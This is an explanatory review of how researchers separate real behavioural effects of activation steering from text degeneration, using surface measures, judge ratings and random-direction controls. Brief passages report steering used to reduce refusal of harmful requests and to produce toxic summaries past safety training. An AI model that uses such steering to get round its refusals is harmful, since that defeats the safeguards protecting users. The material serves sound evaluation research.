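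Large models can also lose coherence under strong steering. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) swept strength on sixteen models with 100 harmful requests, and found that text quality broke down at the highest setting in both Qwen2.5-72B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. A keyword classifier labelled both models' degenerate outputs as refusals. The steering was meant to reduce refusal, so refusal appeared to return at maximum strength, as if the vector had stopped working. In the Qwen3.5-27B sweep, broken text had instead made the model look harmless.

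### Invented facts come before loops

Researchers can detect an earlier stage of damage in summaries, because they can compare each summary with its source. Braun and colleagues had models summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers while steering topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability. They tested eleven strengths from −5 to 5, using 250 documents in most settings.

Quality dropped substantially beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. At first, the summaries stayed readable but contained invented facts that fit the steering. For example, a vector for positive sentiment sometimes made the model add happy events that the article did not mention. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the vector. Sentiment steering produced many more invented facts than readability steering, probably because a model can simplify its sentences without changing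 the facts.

The first stage does not fit neatly into either kind of effect. A summary with an invented happy ending is more cheerful and reads well, and the change may well depend on the steering direction, so by those criteria the higher sentiment score is a targeted effect. But the summary is also a worse response to the prompt, which a fluency measure would not detect. Studies that steer open-ended answers have no source text to compare with, so the same damage could go unnoticed.

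At the second stage, the effect on the score depends on the scoring method:

- Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 and then fell at 5 as the text degraded.
- Sentiment scores in Llama 8B kept rising with strength across the whole range.
- Readability measures for Llama 3B began to disagree with one another above 2.
- Toxicity in Llama 8B barely moved until about 2, and then rose as the text fell apart.

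Disagreement between measures that normally agree is a warning sign that is easy to check. It probably works because each measure responds to different features of the text, and loops distort those features in different ways.

For toxicity, steering alone mostly produced loops of toxic words, which a toxicity classifier scores highly even though they insult nobody in particular. Braun and colleagues conclude that safety training stops the models from writing coherent toxic summaries. But adding a prompt that encouraged toxicity made Llama 3B's summaries more toxic at moderate strengths, without the text breaking down completely. So the model could write such summaries, and the strength sweep alone underestimated what steering could do.

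Prompts also helped shift sentiment. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift average sentiment by half a point, while steering with a matching prompt needed 0.5. This advantage shrank as the strength grew.

### Steering fewer tokens and fewer components

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* reports that steering only the early tokens reduces collapse and preserves the steering effect. This is consistent with the account that damage builds up as the text grows. Also, if the behaviour persists when most of the collapse is gone, the collapse was not needed to produce it.

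The drawbacks of steering less vary between methods. Braun and colleagues tried skipping the edit at any token whose activation already pointed strongly enough in the desired direction. Quality improved, but control weakened. In tests of toxicity reduction on Llama 3.1 8B, *Right Token, Right Time* compares full steering with partial steering, set by a parameter p that runs from 0 (no steering) to 1 (full steering). Full steering raised a repetition measure from 0.01 to 0.12 and roughly doubled perplexity. At p = 0.2, repetition was 0.03 and perplexity was 18 per cent above the unsteered level. Partial steering therefore avoided most of the increase in both measures, but the replies still followed instructions less well than unsteered ones: a judge model rated the steered reply better in 39.6 per cent of comparisons, against 38.4 per cent under full steering.

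Izawa and colleagues restricted the edit to fewer components instead of fewer tokens. The attention step in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. In each model, the researchers identified three heads in one layer that contributed most to all six personas. They steered only those heads and compared the results with those from adding a vector at four other places, including the residual stream.

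To compare whole sweeps, they found the highest trait score possible at each level of coherence, then averaged these scores over coherence levels from 80 up to the highest level that every method reached. For the humorous persona in Qwen, this average was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream at the end of a layer and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, where steering the stream just after the attention step amplified the trait more.

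Curves like these show more than a single sweep can. If one method reaches a trait score of 60 with coherent text and another reaches it only with broken text, the trait does not depend on the text breaking down. This inference holds only at strengths where the better method's text stays coherent, and it does not explain why the worse method scored as it did.

### When strong steering reverses the effect

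In *Persona Vectors in Games*, steering Qwen 2.5-7B against altruism worked weakly down to a strength of −2, where the model became slightly more self-interested. At more negative strengths, its offers rose again in both the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game. A selfish player might offer more in the Ultimatum Game because the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing, but has no such reason in the Dictator Game, where the other player can't reject it.

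The paper suggests that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so subtracting one does not produce the other. Loss of coherence is a serious alternative explanation, because at large strengths of either sign the replies varied less, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and sometimes ended in a choice that did not match their reasoning.

Confused replies would tend to push the average up, because the unsteered model gives only $15 out of a possible $100. Suppose that three-quarters of the steered replies are coherent and give $10 on average, while the rest give amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, which average $50. The overall average then rises from $15 to $20, even though the coherent replies give less on average than the unsteered model did.

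The researchers had a judge model rate the coherence of replies at all strengths. The ratings fell as the edits grew, so the main analysis mostly stayed between −3 and 3. But the reversal starts at −2, inside that range, and the paper doesn't report the average offer for coherent replies alone, so nobody has checked whether the reversal also occurs in coherent text.

Filtering by the same ratings might not settle it either. The judge's instructions were to ignore whether an answer was correct or logical, so a reply that argues for keeping everything and then gives away $60 could receive a high coherence score, and replies like that could cause the reversal. Word counts are ambiguous too. At −3, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per Dictator Game reply, compared with 0.2 times without steering. The model still wrote like a calculating player while its offers were rising, which fits a mismatch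 between argument and choice at least as well as it fits a separate direction for selfishness.

Other sweeps with strong negative strengths make the suspicion reasonable. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) subtracted a sycophancy vector from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its main measure compared the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing answers, so it did not assess the quality of longer text. When the model wrote freely, large negative strengths produced brittle, pathological contradiction rather than just less agreement.

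A reversal is easier to interpret when the behavioural score measures degeneration. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) steers models that refine a whole passage over many steps, to make them repeat themselves less. Repetition fell at first, then rose again when the steering strength became too large. A researcher who saw only the rise might conclude that the vector points the wrong way.

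### What two curves say about cause

A sweep over the edit strength α shows where the behavioural score and coherence each start to change. If the behavioural score changes over a range where nearly every output stays coherent, loss of coherence cannot be the main reason. Once both are changing, a correlation between them is weak evidence that one affects the other, because α affects both and could make them change together anyway.

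In the Qwen3.5-27B sweep, the published counts show fully intact text at only one strength, where the score had hardly changed. At strength 3, 40 harmful outputs passed the coherence threshold, compared with one at strength 1. These counts are evidence that behaviour changed, which the curves alone could not have shown.

The choice of damage measure matters just as much. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) selects the setting with the largest behavioural gain among those that lower scores on a set of capability benchmarks by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Across four models and seven behaviours, settings within the limit could still harm capabilities outside the set, or carry over unevenly to free writing.

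Izawa and colleagues found a larger gap between benchmark scores and the coherence of generated text. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within half a percentage point for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the model's replies had become incoherent. A multiple-choice answer leaves little room for a model to loop or trail off. Perplexity did not show the asymmetry between the two directions in Qwen, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only after coherence had collapsed. With MMLU as the second curve, the sweep would have shown a persona growing stronger with almost no damage to the model.

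Checking whether incoherent outputs caused the change in the behavioural score requires both a behavioural score and a coherence score for every output. The average of each score at each strength is not enough, even with a good coherence measure.

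## What repeated trigrams, word counts and other surface measures detect

Surface measures take less compute than any other way of giving each output its own coherence score. A program calculates them from the words of an output, or from the probabilities of those words, without judging what the text means. Each measure detects only some forms of degeneration, and a few give broken text better scores than good text.

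### Counting repeats in a looping sentence

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, towards the concept "carrot". One output repeated the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Two copies of that sentence are enough to show how the usual counts work.

Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the two copies contain 20 words, of which six are distinct: if, you, are, a, carrot and then. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, here 6/20, or 0.30. A low ratio means that the text keeps reusing a small vocabulary.

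A trigram is a sequence of three consecutive words. The 20 words contain 18 trigrams, beginning with "if you are", "you are a" and "are a carrot", and only eight of the 18 are distinct. The repeated-trigram ratio is

1 − (distinct trigrams) / (all trigrams) = 1 − 8/18 = 0.56

This formula counts only the later occurrences of a trigram as repeats. Another formula counts every occurrence of a trigram that appears more than once, including the first. In the two copies, only "a carrot if" and "carrot if you" appear once, because they span the join. The other 16 trigrams all count as repeated, which gives 16/18, or 0.89. A paper could call either number the share of repeated trigrams, so readers can't interpret its threshold unless the paper states its formula.

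| Text | Words | Type-token ratio | Repeated-trigram ratio | Share of trigrams occurring more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot sentence, once | 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Carrot sentence, twice | 20 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Carrot sentence, ten times | 100 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "Carrot", 20 times | 20 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 20 different words in random order | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A single word | 1 | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

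The first three rows contain the same sentence, but the scores get worse the longer the loop runs, so they depend partly on the token limit. The last two rows are broken text with a perfect type-token ratio. A one-word reply has no trigrams, and a program that returns zero in that case records the reply as free of repetition.

### The Eiffel Tower sweep

David Louapre of Hugging Face tracked several easily computed measures alongside judged scores in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*. To imitate Golden Gate Claude, he steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower, from a layer halfway through the model. At each steering strength from 0 to about 14, the model answered 50 prompts in up to 256 tokens.

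A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and fluency. The simpler measures were the share of repeated trigrams, the presence of the word "eiffel", and "surprise", the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens under the unsteered model.

Below a strength of 5, the answers looked like those of the unsteered model. Between 5 and 10, the concept score rose while fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths the concept score fell again, because the model was writing "E E E E E" instead of mentioning the tower. The overall judged score was highest at 8.5, a little over half the typical activation length of about 15 at that layer.

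The usable range of steering strengths was narrow and varied with the prompt. In informal trials, a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but had no obvious effect on a request for business ideas. A strength of 11 made the business ideas mention the tower the model was being steered toward, but turned the answer about identity into gibberish. An average over prompts at one strength can therefore mix unchanged answers with incoherent ones.

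Louapre then repeated the test at strength 8.5 with 400 new prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. The mean fluency score was 0.78 out of 2, compared with 1.55 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower. The mean share of repeated trigrams was 0.27. He suggests that in short answers, values above 0.2 tend to mean enough repetition to harm fluency, so even the best strength in this sweep exceeded that threshold on average.

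That level is a rough guide. Louapre defines the measure as the ratio of repeated trigrams to all trigrams, which fits both formulas above. Under either formula, a single copy of the carrot sentence exceeds 0.2. He did not test the level against human ratings of individual answers. Longer answers have more chances to repeat a phrase, so the same cut-off would be stricter for a 500-word answer than for a 50-word one.

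The sweep also shows how the measures moved together:

| | Judged concept | Judged instruction following | Judged fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trigrams | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Surprise | 0.57 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| Word "eiffel" present | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Repetition closely followed the loss of fluency, as expected for a model that failed mainly by looping. Its zero correlation with the concept score does not mean the two were independent, because the concept score rose and then fell over the sweep while repetition kept rising. For example, three points with concept scores of 0, 1 and 0 and repetition of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 have a correlation of exactly zero, although the concept is lost as repetition rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

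The "eiffel" count agreed only moderately with the judge. An answer can refer to the tower without naming it, and the steered model sometimes misspelled the name, which the judge still accepted. The judge also sometimes wrongly rejected references to Paris or to a large metal structure. The presence of the word gave almost no information about fluency.

Surprise rose both when an answer mentioned the tower unexpectedly and when it fell apart. Louapre therefore aimed for a middle value when he later searched for better settings. Where the judged scores gave the search nothing to work with, it minimised

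|surprise − 1.2| + 3 × repeated-trigram share

He fitted the formula's constants, 1.2 and 3, to the average judged score for one concept in one model, and there is no reason to expect the same values elsewhere. He also does not state whether the correlations compare individual answers or averages at each strength, which matters for anyone who wants to use the repetition measure as a filter.

### Why a loop has low perplexity

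Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that a model gives to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

Suppose the first ten tokens of a 100-token loop have a probability of 0.05 each. The other 90 copy what came before, and a model that has seen the pattern gives each of them a probability of 0.99. The perplexity of the whole text is then about 1.4, far better than that of ordinary prose. Such values are realistic, since Chen and Wang found that probabilities in their repeated passages rose steeply within a few copies.

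Macocco and colleagues give examples from their own outputs, with perplexity computed by a separate model, OLMo2-13B:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated with small variations | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

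Of the four texts, the loop has the lowest perplexity and the well-formed question has the highest. The question is short, so one unexpected word raises its average a lot. Any upper limit on perplexity low enough to reject the loop would also reject the other three texts.

Loops distort some perplexity tests but not all of them. Aparin and Gaintseva measured perplexity on fixed, human-written text, so the model could not lower it by repeating itself. This test measures damage to the model's predictions but does not score any particular output. To score an output, researchers have to measure the perplexity of the generated text under the unsteered model or an outside model, and repetitive text can then get a good score.

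### Agreement with a judge across 48 averages

Macocco and colleagues also tested how well perplexity and type-token ratio follow judged fluency. They used four open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They tested these eight models under six conditions, for 48 combinations in total: unmodified, prompted, lightly fine-tuned, and steered by each of three methods.

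For each combination, the model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 60 concepts, from short prompts such as "Describe a place". OLMo2-32B, an open judge model, rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on fluency, presence of the concept and instruction following.

To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. They used weighted kappa to measure agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for the presence of the concept and 0.46 for instruction following. The judge and the human rater gave the same fluency score in 1,004 of 1,188 tabulated cases and differed by two points in 15.

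On a separate set of 30 texts, the human raters agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.82 across all measures. The judge is therefore a usable but noisier substitute for a human rater, and any surface measure that closely tracks the judge's scores also tracks some of its errors.

The researchers then ranked the 48 combinations by average fluency and by each simple measure. The rank correlation was 0.81 for type-token ratio and 0 for perplexity. Loops lower perplexity, while garbled text and unusual but fluent prose both raise it, so both high and low values can come from good or bad text. Macocco and colleagues conclude that perplexity may still suit comparisons between models but is unreliable for individual texts. Their examples support the claim about individual texts, but the zero correlation counts against using perplexity to compare models, since it comes from comparing averages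 across models and methods.

A correlation of 0.81 between averages does not show that type-token ratio can pick out the broken outputs. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 outputs at each of two strengths. The lower strength produces 100 loops, 200 good lists and 700 passages of prose, and the higher strength produces 400 loops, 200 good lists and 400 passages of prose. Every loop and list has a ratio of 0.3, and every passage of prose has a ratio of 0.7.

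The average ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.46 as the strength rises, so it correctly shows which setting is worse. But no threshold separates the loops from the lists. At the lower strength, a filter that removes everything below 0.5 discards two good lists for every loop.

Differences between the models may also account for some of the 0.81 correlation. Steering barely affected the instruction-tuned models, which stayed almost perfectly fluent. They also tended to write shorter texts with more varied vocabulary, and short texts have higher type-token ratios for reasons unrelated to coherence. If half of the 48 combinations pair high fluency with short answers, length alone could produce a good part of the correlation. Macocco and colleagues checked that raising the limit from 100 to 300 tokens hardly changed the relative differences. That rules out a problem with the limit, but models that stop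 early will still write shorter texts. A correlation within the base models alone would be more informative.

Type-token ratio suited this experiment partly because successful steering often ended with the model repeating the target word. Macocco and colleagues warn that the ratio may not be sensitive enough for methods that harm fluency more subtly.

Some failures are visible only when outputs are compared. A model that answers every prompt with the same well-written sentence has a high type-token ratio and no loops. Macocco and colleagues also computed "generation similarity", the average similarity between outputs after an embedding model turns each one into a vector that represents its topic. This measure can detect a model that ignores its prompts, but it also rises when steering works as intended, because outputs steered towards a topic such as carrots resemble one another.

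The same embeddings also provided a behavioural score that takes little compute, the similarity between a text and the name of the concept. Its averages had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept ratings. Yet the loop about carrots scored 0.600, while the two informative sentences about carrots scored 0.542. The judge was instructed to disregard grammar and coherence when rating the concept, so close agreement between the two scores does not rule out a breakdown effect.

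### An audit in which two detectors disagree

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared surface measures on text from Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered with single features or with several at once. Their first detector flags an output if any of three rules applies:

- the output is shorter than 20 characters
- the same word occurs at least six times in a row
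- the same character occurs at least 21 times in a row.

These rules miss text that repeats whole phrases. The carrot loop would pass all three at any length, because no word in it directly follows itself. The researchers therefore added two measures. The diversity ratio is the average type-token ratio of the steered outputs divided by that of the unsteered outputs for the same prompts, so 1 means normal variety. An output counts as "intact" if it repeats no five-word sequence and its type-token ratio is above 0.60.

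| Steering | Flagged by the three rules | Diversity ratio | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, +500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen, three features together, +500, practical prompts | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Qwen, the same three features, −1000 | 30.6% | 0.95 | not given |
| Qwen, three unrelated features, −500 | 54.2% | 1.17 | not given |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature, −200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
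| Llama, feature for AI capabilities, +10, practical prompts | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

Steering strengths are not comparable between models, because typical activation vectors have a length of about 1,577 in Qwen but 35 in Llama. The practical prompts ask for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

In the second row, the detector flagged no outputs, but vocabulary diversity was about a third of normal and none of the outputs were intact. In the third row, the detector flagged nearly a third of the outputs, but diversity was almost normal. A study that used only one of these measures would have missed the damage in one of the two settings.

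Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the disagreement to two forms of repetition, loops of adjacent words and recycled phrases. This explains the second row better than the third. A long run of one word has a type-token ratio near zero, so many such runs should have pulled the average down. The detector also flags very short outputs and long runs of one character, and both can have a high type-token ratio. A mixture of these with ordinary loops, or with text made of random words, could leave the average unchanged. The fourth row also fits this explanation, because more than half the outputs triggered a rule while average diversity rose above normal. Reporting each rule separately would show whether the explanation is correct.

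The extra measures changed how the researchers read one of their main results. The disclaimer feature in Qwen is active when the model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of replies to questions such as "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. At +500 only 34.4 per cent did, and many replies were instead about deep contemplation and introspection. Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, and most of the others soon began to repeat phrases. The result had looked like a coherent change of voice because no output was flagged.

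Steering Gemma's disclaimer feature to −200 reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Diversity was normal and 32 of 36 replies were intact. The change in voice therefore occurred in text that passed every surface check in the study, whereas the change in Qwen occurred mostly in text that failed one.

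These measures have not been checked against human judgement either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the 0.60 limit and the rule about five-word sequences by looking at outputs, and they say a test against human ratings is still missing. In a separate blind review of ten suspicious settings, every verdict was degeneration, which agreed with the diversity measure. But the reviewers were told to reject by default, and the ten included no sound settings to show whether they would have accepted one.

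### How well surprise works as a gate

In the same study, the researchers set a rule in advance for finding features that switch a model from one coherent style to another. To qualify, a setting had to have fewer than 10 per cent of its outputs flagged and an average surprise, computed by the unsteered model, below twice its normal value. They applied the rule to 12,000 outputs from 50 Qwen features at five strengths each.

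The rule selected one feature, and its outputs were junk, just a few words repeated with commas between them. Their type-token ratio was 0.09, compared with 0.62 normally. The three-rule detector flagged nothing because the commas kept identical words apart. The pattern was also easy to predict, so its surprise was only 1.3 times the normal value. The same rule rejected the disclaimer feature's contemplative style, whose surprise was 6.8 times normal.

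Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that surprise works backwards as a coherence check because it favours recycled text over a real change of style. In two cases, the surprise limit rejected text that was largely damaged. The rejected contemplative outputs were mostly recycled phrases, and reviewers also judged the outputs to be degenerate in the other setting with very high surprise, 7.3 times normal.

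Measuring surprise also revealed damage that the three rules missed. When the researchers steered against three features together at −500, the model wrote recipes with intact headings but invented words instead of content, such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". The detector flagged 4.2 per cent of outputs at this setting, but average surprise was 4.4 times normal.

But surprise did not increase steadily with damage. With the same three features at +500, surprise was 1.84 and the detector flagged no outputs. At +1000, surprise fell to 1.33 and the detector flagged every output. High surprise is therefore a good reason to read the outputs, but they can be incoherent even when surprise is low.

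### Length can change in either direction

Word count is the simplest surface measure. Some broken outputs stop almost at once, like the near-empty replies in the Qwen3.5-27B sweep, while loops often run to the token limit. A check for only very short or only very long outputs will miss the other kind, and an average word count may not reveal either.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) used output length to detect degenerate text when comparing steering methods on two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which activations vary most across texts about a concept and shrinks the others. The researchers called a configuration (one combination of method, layer, strength and other settings) degenerate if its average output was more than twice as long as the unsteered model's. They checked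 by hand that this rule caught the main failure, repetitive text that filled the token limit.

By this rule, 58 per cent of the configurations that added an average activation were degenerate, as were 30 per cent of those that added a difference of averages. Blending the conceptor's output with the original activation gave a rate of 13 per cent. Replacing the activation with the conceptor's output raised that to 38 per cent, a higher rate than for adding a difference of averages, but it also steered more strongly.

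These percentages depend on which settings the researchers tried. Including more high strengths in the search would raise a method's percentage, even if the method stayed the same. The methods also use strength differently, so the same strength value can produce different edits. Comparing the methods at settings with the same behavioural effect would better show which is safer.

Average length can also look normal when every output is broken. Suppose the unsteered model writes 100 tokens on average and the limit is 250. If half of the steered outputs stop immediately and the other half loop to the limit, their average is 125, well below the 200 (twice the unsteered average) needed to call the configuration degenerate. If the limit were less than twice the unsteered average, no configuration could reach the threshold. A vector that makes answers more detailed could also push the average past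 the threshold while the text stays coherent.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) instead classified each output separately in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. They steered verb tense and aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, for example to turn a sentence from the past into the future. They counted an output as degenerate if it had no verb or if its word sequences were too repetitive or too uniform.

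Both conditions are needed, because only the verb test rejects "The old red carrot", which repeats nothing, and only the repetition test rejects the carrot loop, which has plenty of verbs. A rule like this lets researchers measure the share of outputs that show the steered tense and are not degenerate. At the best settings in their search, that share was 94 per cent for Llama and 96 per cent for Qwen when the task was to write any sentence in a given tense. For aspect, it fell as low as 18 per cent in harder tasks, where the model had to copy or rewrite a sentence.

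The verb test works because every task in that study requires a complete sentence. It would wrongly reject "Paris" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" The length rule doesn't depend on that requirement, but it applies to a whole configuration, so it cannot show whether the broken outputs were the ones that changed the behavioural score.

### Good text that fails and nonsense that passes

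Some good text is deliberately repetitive. Suppose a song has three 40-word verses and a 24-word chorus sung three times. If nothing else repeats, the second and third choruses contribute 44 repeated trigrams out of 190, a ratio of 0.23. This is above Louapre's warning level, and the alternative formula gives 0.35. Repetition in tables, recipes and computer code can also push the ratio above that level.

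Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran into this problem with their practical prompts. When they steered one Qwen feature to +500, the detector flagged no outputs and the diversity ratio was 0.92, but only 15.6 per cent of outputs were intact. They explain that such answers contain lists, which repeat word sequences by design. The diversity ratio avoids most of this problem because the unsteered answers to the same prompts contain lists too. The ratio still fails if steering changes the format, for example by turning prose into a list.

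Type-token ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because writers run out of new common words. If the number of distinct words grows in proportion to length raised to the power 0.7, a text four times as long has a ratio about a third lower, even if its quality is the same. Longer answers alone might then explain a diversity ratio of 0.65, but could not plausibly explain the 0.16 that the disclaimer feature reached at +1000. Comparing only the first 50 words of each answer would remove the effect of length but miss loops that start later. Averaging the ratio over successive 50-word windows avoids both problems.

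Fluent nonsense is harder to detect. Shuffling the words of a good answer doesn't change its word count or type-token ratio, and usually breaks up any repeated trigrams. Perplexity would rise, so it can detect this failure even though it misses loops. But none of these measures detects a well-written answer to the wrong question, or the invented facts that Braun and colleagues found in steered summaries.

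Once researchers know what the nonsense looks like, they can write a rule to count it, but that rule will not find new kinds of failure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched for the codes in capital letters that filled their broken recipes and found them in 7 of 72 outputs. Elsewhere the same rule flagged the ordinary abbreviation in "fiscal year (FY)".

### Scores without steering

Without steering, seven of Qwen's 96 replies to questions about itself were not intact, although none triggered the three-rule detector. With steering at +500, 84 were not intact. The threshold was uncalibrated, but it was the same for both sets, so the comparison still supports a large loss of coherence.

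An unsteered baseline has to use the same prompts and format as the steered runs. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave prompts in chat format to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which has no training in conversation, it produced gibberish without any steering. They had to switch to plain text to compare it with the chat version. Anyone who steered the base model in chat format without an unsteered run would have attributed the gibberish to the vector.

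## Controls that steer in random directions

A steering vector might lower a model's cooperation score because it points away from cooperation, or because any edit that large changes the model's answers. Comparison with an unsteered run can't separate these explanations, so researchers also steer in directions unrelated to the behaviour. If a random vector of equal length changes the score as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the chosen direction matters.

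Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a small test of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model that reasons at length before answering. The model often writes paragraphs that express doubt about its earlier work, starting with words like "Wait". Vitenko built one vector to make it continue and another to make it express doubt. He added a vector at one paragraph break, at a relative strength of 0.25, and counted how often the next paragraph started by expressing doubt.

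| Vector added | At ordinary breaks | At breaks where "Wait" originally followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| "Doubt" | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| "Continue" | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

At ordinary breaks, the "continue" vector and the random one lowered doubt by the same amount, so that drop is no evidence that the "continue" direction itself matters. At the other breaks, the "continue" vector lowered doubt by 22 points and the random one by only 2, so the direction mattered there. Vitenko kept the strength low because the control vectors also suppressed doubt at higher strengths.

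### Four kinds of control

Each of the common controls tests a different explanation:

- A norm-matched random control is an edit of the same length as the steering vector, in a direction chosen at random. It shows what a disturbance of that length does by itself.
- A shuffled-label control repeats the construction of the vector after randomly swapping which texts count as showing the behaviour. The texts and the calculation stay the same, so it tests whether the labels mattered. The swapped differences partly cancel, so researchers have to rescale the result to the original length.
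- An unrelated-concept control is a vector for something else, such as dolphins in a study of owls. It shows whether any meaningful direction would have moved the score.
- The reversed vector has the same length as the original and lies along the same line, so the score should move the other way. If both signs move it the same way, loss of coherence is a likely reason.

### A random direction that changed the stories

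Steering in a random direction can shift a score without making the text incoherent. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, where they steered the open model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct while it wrote long stories. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether the next event would be "social", meaning a change in relationships or social structure, and used the classifier's weights as the steering direction.

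The model wrote 2,400 stories, four for each of 100 random seeds at each of six strengths. Of each four, one was unsteered, one was steered towards social events, one was steered away from them, and one was steered along a random direction perpendicular to the social-events direction. A judge model listed and labelled the main events in each story without being told which condition the story came from. The behavioural score was the average share of social events per story, counting a story with no events as zero.

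The table gives the differences, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction.

| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events, against unsteered | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Away from social events, against unsteered | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Random, against unsteered | −6.58 | −7.81 |
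| Towards social events, against random | +23.70 | +33.88 |
| Away from social events, against random | −17.78 | −24.88 |

At strength 16, steering in a random direction lowered the score by about a quarter as much as steering away from social events did. Without this control, the whole 24-point drop would have looked like an effect of the chosen direction. The chosen direction's effect still differed clearly from the random one's, with p-values below 0.001 in all four comparisons after Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for running several tests. The correction accounted for the two comparisons at each strength, but not for the study trying six strengths.

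Degeneration explains little of these differences. At strength 16, none of the unsteered or randomly steered stories was degenerate. Among the 100 stories steered away from social events, three were degenerate and four had no events. If those four would otherwise have had the unsteered average of 39 per cent social events, scoring them as zero lowered the overall score by only about 1.6 points. Broken stories would also lower the score, so they don't explain why it rose when stories were steered towards social events. Both changes therefore look like targeted effects.

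The results at strength 8 show a weakness of relying on one random direction. Steering towards social events raised the score by 3.60 points over the unsteered stories, which could easily be chance (p = 0.153). Compared with the random direction, the gain was 6.65 points and was significant in the corrected test (p = 0.006), but nearly half of it arose because the random vector lowered the score. A different random vector might have raised the score and made the same steering look ineffective.

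Jung and colleagues caution that a single random direction is a limited control and does not show what arbitrary directions do. Their p-values measure variation between stories, not between random directions.

### Shorter text that still reaches the right answer

Vitenko's main experiments show that text can become much shorter and still do its job, though a large drop in length may look like degeneration. He used one model to describe activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. He took descriptions of moments just before the model's text expressed self-doubt and edited them to predict another step of the solution instead. He then averaged the differences between the rebuilt activations to get a steering vector, which he added at paragraph breaks at a relative strength of 1.

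In one test, Qwen3-1.7B solved 120 mostly grade-school maths problems. The steered row uses a direction built from 40 worked solutions.

| | Mean tokens | Doubting paragraphs per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2,158 | 13.46 | 92.5% |
| Steered | 1,251 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Random, same length | 2,151 | 10.59 | 89.2% |

Steering shortened the answers by 42 per cent, while the random vector hardly changed their length. Each problem had only one attempt per condition, so the differences in accuracy are within noise. Because an output without a final answer counted as wrong, the model cannot have shortened its answers by stopping early on many problems. It mostly skipped its self-checks and still solved the problems.

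In larger tests, the shorter answers were slightly less accurate. On all 1,319 grade-school problems in the GSM8K test set, a direction built from a single solution cut tokens by 45.8 per cent and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On 500 harder problems, it cut tokens by 31.3 per cent and accuracy by 3.05 points. Three random vectors of equal magnitude made answers to the harder problems 5 to 8 per cent longer and did not lower accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore also depended on the direction, perhaps because some of the skipped checks were useful.

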